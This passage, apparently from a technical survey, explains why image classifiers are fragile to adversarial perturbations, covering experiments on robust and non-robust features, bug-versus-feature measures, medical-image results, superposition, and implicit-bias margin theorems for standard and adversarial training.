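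Suppose d is 10,000, so η is 0.03. A single weak coordinate has the right sign only about 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right about 99.9% of the time. An ℓ∞ attacker with radius 2η = 0.06 can shift this mean to −0.03y, so its sign is then right about 0.1% of the time. The first coordinate is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because a change of 0.06 cannot turn 1 into −1.

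A cleverer combination of the coordinates does not help. After the attack, the weak coordinates look like those of the other class. If the first coordinate is correct, the whole input therefore looks like a clean input from the other class with a misleading first coordinate. The classifier gets the attacked input right only if it would get that clean input wrong. These misleading inputs make up 5% of the clean data, so a classifier with a clean error of 1% can be wrong on at most a fifth of them. Under attack, it can then be right in at most a fifth of the 95% of cases where the first coordinate is correct, which is 19%. Getting the other 5% of cases right under attack would add even more clean error for the same gain in robust accuracy. In general, if the first coordinate is correct with probability p, a classifier with a clean error of at most δ has a robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 −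 p). At 96% clean accuracy, the limit is 76%.

Tsipras and colleagues also compared the two training objectives for a support vector machine, a linear classifier, with a slightly larger η of at least 4/√d and p of at most 0.975. Minimising the clean loss gives more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy at a radius of 2η. With the adversarial loss, clean and robust accuracy are both p. They assumed full knowledge of the distribution and perfect optimisation in both cases, so the difference comes from the objective alone.

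This distribution is constructed so that robustness conflicts with clean accuracy, but standard training can make a network use fragile features even without that conflict, as it does with the data points z and −z.

On MNIST, Tsipras and colleagues found that a linear classifier trained the standard way gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while an adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. Standard training on only the well-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier.

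Adversarial training can also reduce a feature's weight without removing it. Ilyas and colleagues analysed two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and the same covariance. If the coordinates are independent, the best clean classifier weights each one by its mean divided by its variance. Adversarial training at a small ℓ2 radius learns the same means but, in a slightly simplified version of the problem, replaces each variance s by

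s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4)

where λ gets smaller as ε grows. Take one coordinate with mean 1 and variance 1, and another with mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. Both means are one standard deviation from zero, so the coordinates are equally informative, but a shift of 0.2 is enough to swap the classes in the second. Standard training gives them weights of 1 and 10. With λ = 10, adversarial training gives them weights of about 0.84 and 0.73.

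### Standard training on images rebuilt from robust features

If standard networks are fragile because of the features in their data, removing the non-robust features should make standard training produce robust networks. Nobody can list the features of a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to choose them. The procedure for CIFAR-10 was as follows:

1. Adversarially train a ResNet-50 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, and let g(x) be the outputs of its last hidden layer.
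2. For each training image x with label y, pick another training image at random, whatever its class.
3. Change that second image by 1,000 steps of gradient descent so that its g comes as close as possible to g(x).
4. Add the result to a new training set with the label y.

The rebuilt image should contain the features of x that the robust network uses. Its other features should still come mostly from the random image, so they should have no connection with y. Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on the rebuilt images with standard training and tested it on the original test images. In a second version, they started step 3 from random noise. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network in step 1.

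| Training method and data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 radius 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, rebuilt from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, rebuilt from the robust network, starting from noise | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
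| Standard, rebuilt from the standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The control shows that rebuilding images does not by itself make the networks trained on them robust. Gradient masking is also an unlikely explanation, since neither PGD with up to 2,500 steps nor an attack with a different loss lowered robust accuracy by more than 2 percentage points. The results also held when the new network had a different architecture from the original, so the images do not simply encode one network's weights.

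The same training algorithm gave almost no robustness on one dataset and a fair amount on another, so the algorithm alone cannot explain fragility. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) take this as a counterexample to any claim that batch normalisation, gradient descent or ResNets make networks fragile whatever the data. They add that the dataset need not be the only cause, since some architectures might be unable to learn its non-robust features. Adversarial training also contributed to the robustness, because the rebuilt images got their robust features from an adversarially trained network.

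The new networks are also much less robust than the adversarially trained one. At a radius of 0.25, one of them had a robust accuracy of 77.33% on the rebuilt images it was trained on, 62.49% on rebuilt test images and 48.27% on ordinary test images. The first drop comes from failing to generalise to new images, and the second from the difference between rebuilt and ordinary images.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with larger perturbations. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the network trained on rebuilt images had a robust accuracy of 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. A perturbation of that size can have an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, seven times the radius at which Ilyas and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 48%. Crawford and colleagues attribute the gap to non-robust features that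 remain in the rebuilt images, so the robust network's last layer evidently does not filter out all of them.

### Learning from adversarial examples with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues next tested whether non-robust features are enough to classify new images. If adversarial perturbations only exploited accidents of a particular network, a second network could learn nothing general from them. The test worked like this:

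1. Train a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with standard training.
2. Give each training image a target class, chosen at random or by moving one place along the list of classes, so that every cat gets the target "deer".
3. Use 100 steps of PGD to make the network predict the target, changing the image by at most 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm.
4. Label the perturbed image with its target and train a new network on these images alone.
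5. Test the new network on unaltered test images with their true labels.

A person looking at the training set would see slightly altered images of cats labelled "deer", deer labelled "dog" and so on. The ℓ2 radius was 3 for Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine.

| Training data | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | Restricted ImageNet, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
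| Adversarial examples, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Adversarial examples, targets one class along | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The second kind of target gives the stronger evidence. To a person, every training image looks like the class one place before its label. A network that learned to match those looks to the labels would call every clean cat a deer, and its accuracy on the true labels would be near zero. The CIFAR-10 network gave the true label on 43.7% of test images and the shifted label on only 16.2%.

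We can follow the same steps in the linear example. An attacker with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.25 who targets the weights z moves z to a point whose first coordinate is 0.75 and whose other 100 are −0.05. If we label this point −1 and its mirror image +1, gradient descent from zero learns a multiple of the weights (−0.75, 0.05, …, 0.05). The first weight has the wrong sign, but the score at the clean point z is −0.75 + 100 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.25, so the classifier gets z right. If the attacker instead targets the robust weights (1, 0, …, 0), only the first coordinate moves. The learned weights are then all negative, so the classifier gets z wrong.

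This agrees with a control in which Ilyas and colleagues built the CIFAR-10 training set by attacking an adversarially trained network. They perturbed each image toward the next class and labelled it as that class. A new network trained on these images classified only 5.8% of clean test images correctly and assigned 65.5% to the class after the correct one. Perturbations made against the robust network therefore contained few non-robust features for the new network to learn.

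The experiment shows that photographs contain predictive patterns that small perturbations can imitate, and that networks can learn them through standard training even when robust features indicate a different class. It does not measure how much an ordinary network depends on these patterns. An attack may make them stronger or more consistent than they are in natural images, and therefore easier to learn.

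Similar non-robust features could also explain why adversarial examples built on one network often fool another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled images and found that the original network's adversarial examples more often fooled the architectures with higher clean accuracy.

### Objections to the relabelling experiment

When the target labels are random, the attack can make robust features slightly predictive of them. For example, a robust feature might equal +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. It has no correlation with the random labels at first, but if the attack moves it by 0.1 towards each image's new label, a faint correlation appears, and a network can learn it.

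Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested for leakage with ten linear features whose robustness he could verify exactly. A classifier restricted to these features reached 23.5% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 when trained on the random-target images, but 6.81%, which is below chance, when trained on the other set. Leakage could therefore explain part of the 63.3% accuracy from the random-target images, and perhaps more than Goh measured, since non-linear features could leak too. It cannot easily explain the 43.7% accuracy from the other set.

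In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Eric Wallace suggested that the second network may merely be copying the first. His experiments showed that a network can also learn useful things from other kinds of wrong labels. Engstrom and colleagues suggest how this could happen. If a mediocre classifier labels a horse on grass as a frog because of the green background, a new network can learn from that mistake to associate green with frogs, which helps it recognize real frogs. They reply to Wallace that a network can't copy weights from one with a different architecture, and that copying features is their own explanation. They seem right about features, since a copied feature must still predict the class of new photographs to raise test accuracy.

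### Adversarial examples that carry no useful feature

Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples are "bugs", flaws in one particular classifier that reveal nothing about the data. To find them, he trained the ResNet-18 that he wanted to attack and ten more from different random starts. Ordinary targeted PGD lowers the first network's loss for the target class. Nakkiran's attack lowers the sum

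L(attacked network, x, target class) + average of L(other network, x, true class)

so it looks for a perturbation that fools the first network and leaves the other ten correct. He then measured how often these examples fooled a newly trained network, and repeated the relabelling experiment with targets one class along. The radius was 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 2.5 for ℓ2, five times what Ilyas and colleagues had used.

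| Attack | Fools a new network | Relabelling: accuracy on true labels | Relabelling: agreement with shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ∞ | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ2 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Both attacks fooled the original network more than 98% of the time. But a second network trained on the examples from Nakkiran's attack learned almost nothing about the true classes. Instead, it learned to predict the shifted labels from the visible content of the images.

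A network can become fragile even when the data contain no non-robust features. Nakkiran generated images that were entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight noise in each pixel, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. With pixel values near −1 and +1, a linear classifier can separate black from white under ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of their labels. A change of 0.01 per pixel then altered its prediction on almost every test image, although it had been robust after one epoch, before it fitted the wrong labels. Both the pixel noise and the label noise were necessary to make the network fragile.

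Engstrom and colleagues reply that they meant only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing every bug would still leave networks vulnerable. They see further support in the fact that Nakkiran's examples do not transfer, since other networks also learn nothing from perturbations that do not fool them. They also cite the 43.7% and 16.2% figures from their own experiment as evidence that networks can rely more on non-robust features than on robust ones.

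The preference for non-robust features does not hold in every experiment. In Nakkiran's ℓ∞ run with ordinary PGD, the new network followed the shifted labels more often than the true ones, 40.4% to 23.7%, so it relied more on robust features. Non-robust features were still useful, because the misleading robust features alone could not have produced anywhere near 23.7% accuracy on the true labels. Which kind of feature a network relies on more depends on the attack, its radius and probably the details of training.

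### Separating features from bugs

Both sides now agree that the two kinds of adversarial example exist, so it matters how common each is. Crawford and colleagues built a measure from the observation that bugs rarely transfer between networks. For each attacked network, they trained four more with the same architecture and procedure but different random starts, and averaged their output probabilities. They measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between this average on the original image and on its adversarial version, then divided it by the typical distance between clean images of the two classes involved. A value near 1 means that the other networks' outputs changed about as much as they typically differ between the two classes, which suggests that the attack changed a feature of the data, while a value near 0 suggests a bug.

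To test this, they applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to adversarial examples for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 16/255. The network had learned to ignore such changes during training. It still assigned the target label to 95.1% of ordinary PGD examples, but to only 3.9% of examples from Nakkiran's attack, 85.7% of which went back to the correct label. Bugs therefore seem to depend much more than features on the exact arrangement of pixels.

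With standard training, a sizeable share of the successful attacks at small radii exploited bugs, which are weaknesses unconnected with useful features. At larger radii, most of the attacks changed features. Adversarial training protected networks against bugs at small radii, and attackers needed much larger perturbations to change features, about 32/255 on CIFAR-10 and 16/255 on SVHN. Adversarial training therefore appears to remove many bugs as well as redirect a network towards robust features.

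The measure relies on the assumption that four networks with the same architecture share only real features of the data. If the architecture or training procedure gave all four the same flaw, the measure would count it as a feature. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may fail where training runs differ a lot, and that features and bugs probably lie on a continuum.

### Medical images

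In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the relabelling experiment on five medical datasets from the MedMNIST collection. They used a wide ResNet, 32-by-32-pixel images and an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. Because some classes are much larger than others, they reported balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies.

Networks trained only on relabelled adversarial examples did better than chance on all five datasets. On PathMNIST (tissue slides), their balanced accuracy was 59.24%, compared with about 11% for guessing. On PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays in two classes), it was 81.62%, compared with 50% for guessing.

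Mouton and colleagues conclude that these networks must be using non-robust features alone. That conclusion is too strong for the design, because they chose the target classes at random, and Goh found leakage in that version of the experiment. Repeating the experiment with each target set to the class after the original would be more convincing. Still, leakage would have to be much larger than Goh measured to account for all of the 59.24%.

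They also trained networks adversarially. Under AutoAttack, these networks had a balanced accuracy of 57% to 74%, while the standard networks and those trained on relabelled examples were almost always wrong. Adversarial training lowered balanced accuracy on clean images from 88.55% to 76.08% on PathMNIST and from 82.90% to 72.60% on OctMNIST, a set of retinal scans. Non-robust features may account for much of this drop, but so may the harder optimisation problem of adversarial training.

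Mouton and colleagues give an example of maps showing which pixels in a CT scan most influence each network's answer. The robust network's map concentrates on the kidney and changes little under attack, while the standard network's map looks like noise and changes a great deal. Tsipras and colleagues likewise found that the loss gradients of robust networks matched what people see in an image much better than those of standard networks. Such maps are consistent with the two networks using different features, but they cannot show which features cause the answer.

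### Superposition as a rival explanation

Fragility could instead come from the way a network stores its features. A layer with n units can have at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. If most features are absent from any given image, the network can use these nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than the layer has units. Interpretability researchers call this superposition. They use "feature" to mean a property that corresponds to a direction in a layer's activations, whether or not it predicts the class.

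Features in superposition interfere with each other, because activating one also slightly activates every other feature whose direction overlaps with it. Suppose that 50 features each overlap by 0.1 with the feature for "wings". If just one of them is active, with a strength of 1, it adds a false signal of 0.1 to "wings", which a bias of −0.2 followed by a ReLU removes. If an attacker activates all 50 with a strength of 0.1 each, they add 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5, which is more than the bias can cancel. The network then detects wings although no wing-like pattern is present. The attacker can do the same at every later layer.

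Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that this interference is at least one cause of adversarial examples and possibly the main one. They suggest that networks can learn from relabelled adversarial examples because the perturbations contain mixtures of useful features.

Their first experiments use a toy network from 2022, by Nelson Elhage and colleagues. It compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden units and tries to reconstruct them:

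h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The loss is squared reconstruction error, and there are no classes. Superposition can be measured here as the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of hidden units, which is roughly the number of features stored per dimension. The attack adds a little noise, then takes one gradient step with an ℓ2 length of 10% of the average input norm.

Gorton and Lewis trained 30 such networks and varied how often each input feature was zero. Sparser inputs led to more superposition and greater vulnerability, except for a drop when the network arranged its features in opposite pairs. Because they varied superposition by changing the data, they also changed the inputs on which they tested the networks. They argue that sparser inputs should, if anything, make a network look more robust, because fewer ReLUs are active.

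They next trained the toy networks on an equal mixture of clean and adversarial inputs. At the same sparsity, these networks were more robust and had less superposition than networks given standard training. In the networks they examined closely, the average interference between features was about half as large. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features may matter as well as their number.

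For real images, Gorton and Lewis compared ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet at ℓ2 radii of 0, 1, 3 and 5. Nobody can count the features in such a network directly, so they used sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few directions at a time out of a large learned set. With the same number of directions allowed, reconstruction was better for the more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. The result is evidence that adversarial training changes how a network represents images, but because they manipulated only robustness, the reduced superposition could be a side effect of robustness rather than its cause.

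In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) used the same toy network to try to connect this finding with non-robust features. Elimadi multiplied 30 of the 100 input features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2, and called the small ones non-robust. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly those 70 features at all four levels of sparsity tested, while standard training dropped none at the two highest levels. In this account, adversarial training reduces superposition because it leaves the network with fewer features to store.

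The choice of scales makes the result much less surprising. When each feature is zero 90% of the time, a typical input has about three active large features, each with a value near 5.7, so the input has a length of about 10 and the attack a length of about 1. An active small feature has a value of about 0.19, a fifth of the attack's length. The attack can therefore overwhelm any small feature, while dropping one adds little squared error. Elimadi describes the setup as an approximation of the features that Ilyas and colleagues had in mind, but it contains no labels, so the small features don't predict a class, which is what Ilyas and colleagues meant by "useful".

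The experiment shows that adversarial training causes features to disappear in the toy network, but it gives no evidence that superposition had made the network fragile. If Elimadi's account is right, reduced superposition follows from the loss of non-robust features, and the two explanations would be compatible. A direct test would be to reduce superposition in an image classifier without adversarial training and measure whether robustness improves. Gorton and Lewis say that no method for doing this exists yet.

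## Does gradient descent on clean data favour fragile boundaries?

For linear classifiers and some small networks, theorists have proved that gradient descent tends towards large margins when several boundaries fit the clean data. These margins don't guarantee robustness, because a fragile boundary can have a large margin if the margin uses a different norm from the attack, or if it compares the network's output with the size of its weights instead of measuring a distance between inputs.

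### Margins in linear classifiers

If a linear classifier can separate the training data, the logistic loss has no minimum, because doubling any weights that classify every example correctly lowers it. Gradient descent therefore makes the weights grow without limit, but only their direction affects the boundary. Soudry and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that this direction converges to the one with the largest ℓ2 margin, which puts the boundary as far as possible, in the ℓ2 norm, from the nearest training example. A support vector machine is explicitly designed to find this same boundary, but gradient descent reaches it even though the logistic loss has no term for distance.

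The reason is easiest to see with the exponential loss, exp(−score), where the score is positive when the classifier is right. Each update is a sum of the training examples, each multiplied by its label and its current loss. If two examples have scores of 10 and 11, the one closer to the boundary counts 2.7 times as much in the sum. Once the classifier's weights have grown tenfold, the scores are 100 and 110, and the closer example counts about 22,000 times as much. Eventually the updates depend almost entirely on the examples nearest the boundary, and they push the boundary away from those examples.

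Convergence is very slow. After t steps, the error in direction shrinks roughly as 1/log t, so halving it can require squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

### Training the linear example

In the linear example, the data points z and −z have the same loss and contribute the same update. Each step of gradient descent on clean data is

w ← w + η · p · z, with p = 1/(1 + exp(w·z))

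where η is the learning rate and p is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label. Since p is just a number, weights that start at zero remain a multiple of z. The boundary stays at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.238 from the data however long we train.

Adversarial training at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.25 uses z − 0.25 · sign(w) in place of z. While all the weights are zero, no perturbation changes the loss, so we can take the first step on the clean data. Every weight is then positive, and the attacker moves z to a point whose first coordinate is 0.75 and whose other coordinates are −0.05. Each update now raises the first weight and lowers the others. With a learning rate of 1, training goes as follows:

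| Updates | First weight | Each of the other 100 weights | ℓ∞ distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.073 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1.22 | 0.052 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 1.47 | 0.035 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 1.69 | 0.021 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 1.86 | 0.009 | 0.74 |
| 7 | 2.02 | −0.001 | 0.93 |

The boundary is already robust at 0.25 after two updates. After the seventh, the small weights are slightly negative, so the attacker raises their coordinates to 0.45 instead of lowering them, and the next update makes these weights positive again. As the loss falls, they keep crossing zero in smaller and smaller jumps while the first weight keeps growing, so the direction of the weights converges to (1, 0, …, 0).

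Under a weaker attack of radius 0.1, the attacked point has a first coordinate of 0.9 and other coordinates of 0.1, so every weight keeps growing. The weights' direction converges to (0.9, 0.1, …, 0.1), which puts the boundary at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.27. The small coordinates disappear from the classifier only when the radius reaches 0.2, which is enough to cancel them.

Adversarial training with an ℓ2 attack does not change the direction of w. The shortest path to the boundary is parallel to w, so if w is a multiple of z, the attacked point is too. The direction needs no correction, because the weights z already give the more distant boundary in this norm (2.24 compared with 1). Soudry and colleagues proved more generally that, for any linearly separable data, gradient descent on clean examples tends towards the boundary most robust in ℓ2.

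Deep networks with standard training are fragile in the ℓ2 norm as well, and Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training moved the networks' decision boundaries much farther from the data. The linear theory cannot explain this difference.

### Margins in homogeneous networks

The best-developed theory for non-linear networks concerns homogeneous ones. A network f with weights θ is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a positive number α multiplies its output by a fixed power of α:

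f(x; αθ) = α^L · f(x; θ)

For a two-layer ReLU network with biases in its hidden units but none at the output, L is 2. As with a linear classifier, scaling up the weights does not move the boundary.

Work by Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li and by Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky shows which directions gradient descent can converge to, if its steps are infinitesimally small and the loss is exponential or logistic. Once the loss is low enough for every training example to be right, the direction of the weights converges to a KKT point of this problem:

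minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

Finding the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 is equivalent to finding the largest margin, in the sense of the lowest score divided by ‖θ‖^L. The KKT (Karush–Kuhn–Tucker) conditions are ones that a solution has to satisfy. Besides the constraints themselves, they require that

θ = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ ∇_θ f(xᵢ; θ)

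with no λᵢ negative, and with λᵢ = 0 for every example whose score is above 1. The weights are thus a sum of contributions from the examples with the lowest score. In the linear example, the weights z/5 satisfy the conditions. They give both data points a score of exactly 1, and they equal 0.1 times z plus 0.1 times z again, since −z with the label −1 also contributes z.

For a linear classifier, any KKT point of the margin-maximization problem has the largest margin. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) stresses that this need not hold for neural networks, where the KKT conditions are necessary but not sufficient for the largest margin. According to *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021), the point that training reaches in a two-layer ReLU network may not even be a local optimum of the problem.

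More importantly for robustness, this margin can differ from the distance between an input and the boundary. The two match for a linear classifier in the ℓ2 norm, because ‖w‖₂ is also the steepest slope of the score. In a network with a hidden layer, the size of the weights does not determine the slope near any particular input, so the margin can grow while the boundary gets closer to the data. This may be part of what Mickisch and colleagues observed during standard training.

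Similar theorems now cover more algorithms and networks. *Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to steepest descent, a family of algorithms that includes gradient descent. For each algorithm in the family, a corresponding margin starts to increase once the network fits all its training data. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) covers two optimisers used in practice. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) replaces the assumption of homogeneity with other assumptions. The margin in these extensions is still not a distance between inputs.

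### Fragile two-layer networks

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, used the KKT conditions to prove that gradient descent can reach an ℓ2-fragile network although a robust one exists. Their networks have two layers:

f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ · ReLU(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

The training set consists of m inputs of length √d, where d is the number of dimensions. The inputs have to be nearly perpendicular. If p is the largest value of |xᵢ·xⱼ| for any two different inputs, m can be at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)). That allows about d/3 examples if the inputs are exactly perpendicular, but only √d, up to logarithmic factors, if they are random.

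One of their examples shows why a large margin can make a network fragile. It has more inputs than the theorem allows but is easy to calculate. Take d = 10,000 and one input along each axis, with a single coordinate of 100 and zeros elsewhere. Half of the inputs have the label +1 and half −1. We can build two networks with one hidden unit per input, where the output weight vⱼ equals the label of input j:

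- In the robust network, wⱼ = 2xⱼ/d and the bias is −1. Each input gives its own unit a value of 2 − 1 = 1 and every other unit a value of −1, which the ReLU turns into zero.
- In the fragile network, wⱼ = xⱼ/d and the bias is 0. Each input gives its own unit a value of 1 and every other unit a value of exactly 0.

Both networks give every input a score of 1. To fool the robust network, an attacker has to switch on a unit of the other class, which takes a perturbation of length 50. In the fragile network, all the other units are close to switching on. If the attacker adds 0.04 to each of the other class's 5,000 coordinates in an input with the label +1, each unit of that class outputs only 0.0004, but together they lower the network's output by 2, from 1 to −1. This perturbation has a length of 2.83, while the input has a length of 100.

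The fragile network has the larger margin because it needs no biases. Its squared weights sum to about 10,000, compared with about 20,000 for the robust network. Balancing the sizes of the two layers lowers these sums to 200 for the fragile network and about 20,000 for the robust one, without changing either function. The robust network's biases of −1 keep the other units safely off, but they make the weights larger and the margin smaller.

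Neither of these networks is necessarily the one that training would reach. The theorem deals with that by covering every KKT point. If each class makes up at least some fixed share of the data, there is a vector

u = η · Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, with η > 0

of length at most about √(d/m), up to a constant, that fools the network on every training example. Subtracting u changes the answer for all examples with the label +1, and adding it changes the answer for all those with −1. For about d perpendicular inputs, the length of u stays bounded as d grows. For about √d random ones, it grows roughly as d^(1/4). In both cases Vardi and colleagues construct a network that fits the same examples and withstands perturbations of a length proportional to √d.

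For a training example with the label +1, the proof goes roughly like this:

1. At a KKT point, each hidden unit's weights are a sum of training examples. A unit with a positive output weight contains positive multiples of examples labelled +1 and negative multiples of examples labelled −1. The reverse holds for a unit with a negative output weight.
2. Every training example turns out to have a score of exactly 1, so the output starts at 1.
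3. Subtracting u lowers the input to every positive unit, so these units cannot add more to the output than before.
4. It also raises the input to every negative unit. Some of these units may be off at first, but the KKT conditions keep their inputs from being far below zero. A small part of u brings them up to zero, and the rest makes them subtract at least 2 more from the output.

The inputs have to be nearly perpendicular so that the m terms of u do not cancel each other's effects. Each term can be small because the effects of all m add up. The sum of the terms is also short because they are perpendicular. If each has length about √d/m, the sum has length about √(d/m).

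The proof does not depend on the network's width or starting weights, and u depends only on the data. One perturbation therefore works for all training examples and for every two-layer network that training might reach. Similarly, researchers have found perturbations that fool a real network on many images at once, and others that transfer between networks.

Vardi and colleagues also trained networks on random points with random labels, in 100 to 1,000 dimensions. The perturbation's size stayed well below √d even with d^1.5 examples, which is more than 31,000 in 1,000 dimensions and far more than the theorem allows. In every setting, at least 92% of the examples had scores within 10% of the lowest, and a single perturbation fooled the network on all of them. Changing the network's width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

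### Clustered data and new examples

The theorem of Vardi and colleagues covers robustness only on the training examples, and it requires fewer examples than dimensions. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removes both restrictions by assuming that the data form k clusters. Each cluster has its own label and a centre at distance √d from the origin, and each example is its cluster's centre plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of at most 1 per coordinate. The centres have to be nearly perpendicular, but each cluster can contain many examples.

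If the training set has at least k(ln d)² examples, and no more than an enormous upper limit, then with high probability every KKT point classifies nearly all new examples correctly, however wide the network is. But if both labels have a fair share of the clusters, a single perturbation of length about √(d/k), up to a constant, makes these networks misclassify nearly all new examples, so they are fragile when there are many clusters. When d is large, a network also exists that withstands perturbations of length √d/8.

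Suppose the data has d = 1,000,000 dimensions and 1,600 perpendicular clusters with very little noise. The constructed network has one unit per cluster, with 4/d times the centre as its weights and a bias of −2. At a cluster's centre, that cluster's unit has an input of 2 and the others have −2. These inputs each change by at most 0.004 per unit of distance, so an attacker has to move about 500 to fool the network. A linear classifier can also give a score of 1 or −1 at every centre, if its weights are the sum of all the centres, each multiplied by its label and divided by d. But its score changes by up to 0.04 per unit of distance, so a perturbation of 25 is enough to fool it.

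Frei and colleagues show that trained ReLU networks, though nonlinear, behave like this linear classifier. Near any example, they are sensitive to all k cluster directions, while the robust network is sensitive to only one. An attacker can therefore combine k small changes, much as the ℓ∞ attacker combines the 100 small coordinates in the linear example.

The training data contain enough information for a robust classifier. When the clusters are tight, a nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new input the label of the closest training example, is also accurate, and fooling it takes a perturbation proportional to √d. Extra capacity does not help, because the theorem holds at every width. Bubeck and Sellke's law leaves open whether training will use a large network's capacity to make it smooth, and in this setting gradient descent provably does not.

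### How far the theorems apply

These proofs give a mechanism for ℓ2 fragility, but photographs do not meet their assumptions. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and only 3,072 dimensions, so the images cannot be as close to perpendicular to each other as the proofs require. Pixel brightness is also never negative, which makes most pairs of images far from perpendicular. Frei and colleagues allow many examples, but so few clusters that a linear classifier can separate the data. They conjecture that their results also hold for many more clusters, including when no linear classifier can separate the data.

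Both theorems also assume two-layer networks, infinitesimally small steps and endless training. Vardi and colleagues raised the learning rate by 10% every 100 steps and stopped only when the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, far later than ordinary training stops. Mickisch and colleagues saw the boundary approach the data within 40 epochs, so theorems about endless training cannot fully explain when networks become fragile.

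Robustness also depends on the activation function. Min and Vidal, in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness*, found that shallow networks with a modified ReLU were much more robust than those with a standard ReLU. Gradient descent on clean data therefore does not always produce fragile boundaries, even in small networks.

### The margin under adversarial training

Adversarial training also enlarges a margin, but the attacker moves each example before we measure it. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, proved this for linear classifiers. As long as some linear classifier can withstand the attack on every training example, the direction of the weights converges to the solution of

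max over ‖w‖₂ = 1 of [ min over i and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of yᵢ w·(xᵢ + δ) ]

This is the ℓ2 margin of the data after each example is replaced by the ball or box of allowed inputs around it. In the linear example at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.25, the solution is (1, 0, …, 0). As the radius ε approaches the largest value at which a linear classifier can be robust, the solution approaches the boundary with the largest margin in the attacker's norm.

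Beyond that radius, the adversarial loss has a minimum at finite weights, and minimising it is equivalent to standard training with a penalty on the size of the weights. In the linear example this happens at ℓ∞ radii above 1. The best weights there are all zero, so the classifier gives the same output for every input, like Mądry and colleagues' smallest MNIST networks.

Li and colleagues prove that adversarial training with ℓ2 attacks converges to the same direction as standard training, but potentially much faster. If we choose an attack radius close to the margin, based on the number of steps t, the error in direction falls roughly as 1/√t instead of 1/log t. A strong attack keeps the examples close to the boundary, so the loss stays high and the updates stay large. Li and colleagues note that Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, obtained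 a similar rate on clean data by normalising the gradient.

If deep networks behaved like linear classifiers, ℓ2 adversarial training would merely save time, but in practice it also makes them much more robust.

Lyu and Zhu (2022), in *Implicit bias of adversarial training for deep neural networks*, extended the theory to homogeneous networks. Under adversarial training, the weights converge in direction to a KKT point of

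minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ + δ; θ) ≥ 1 for every i and every allowed δ

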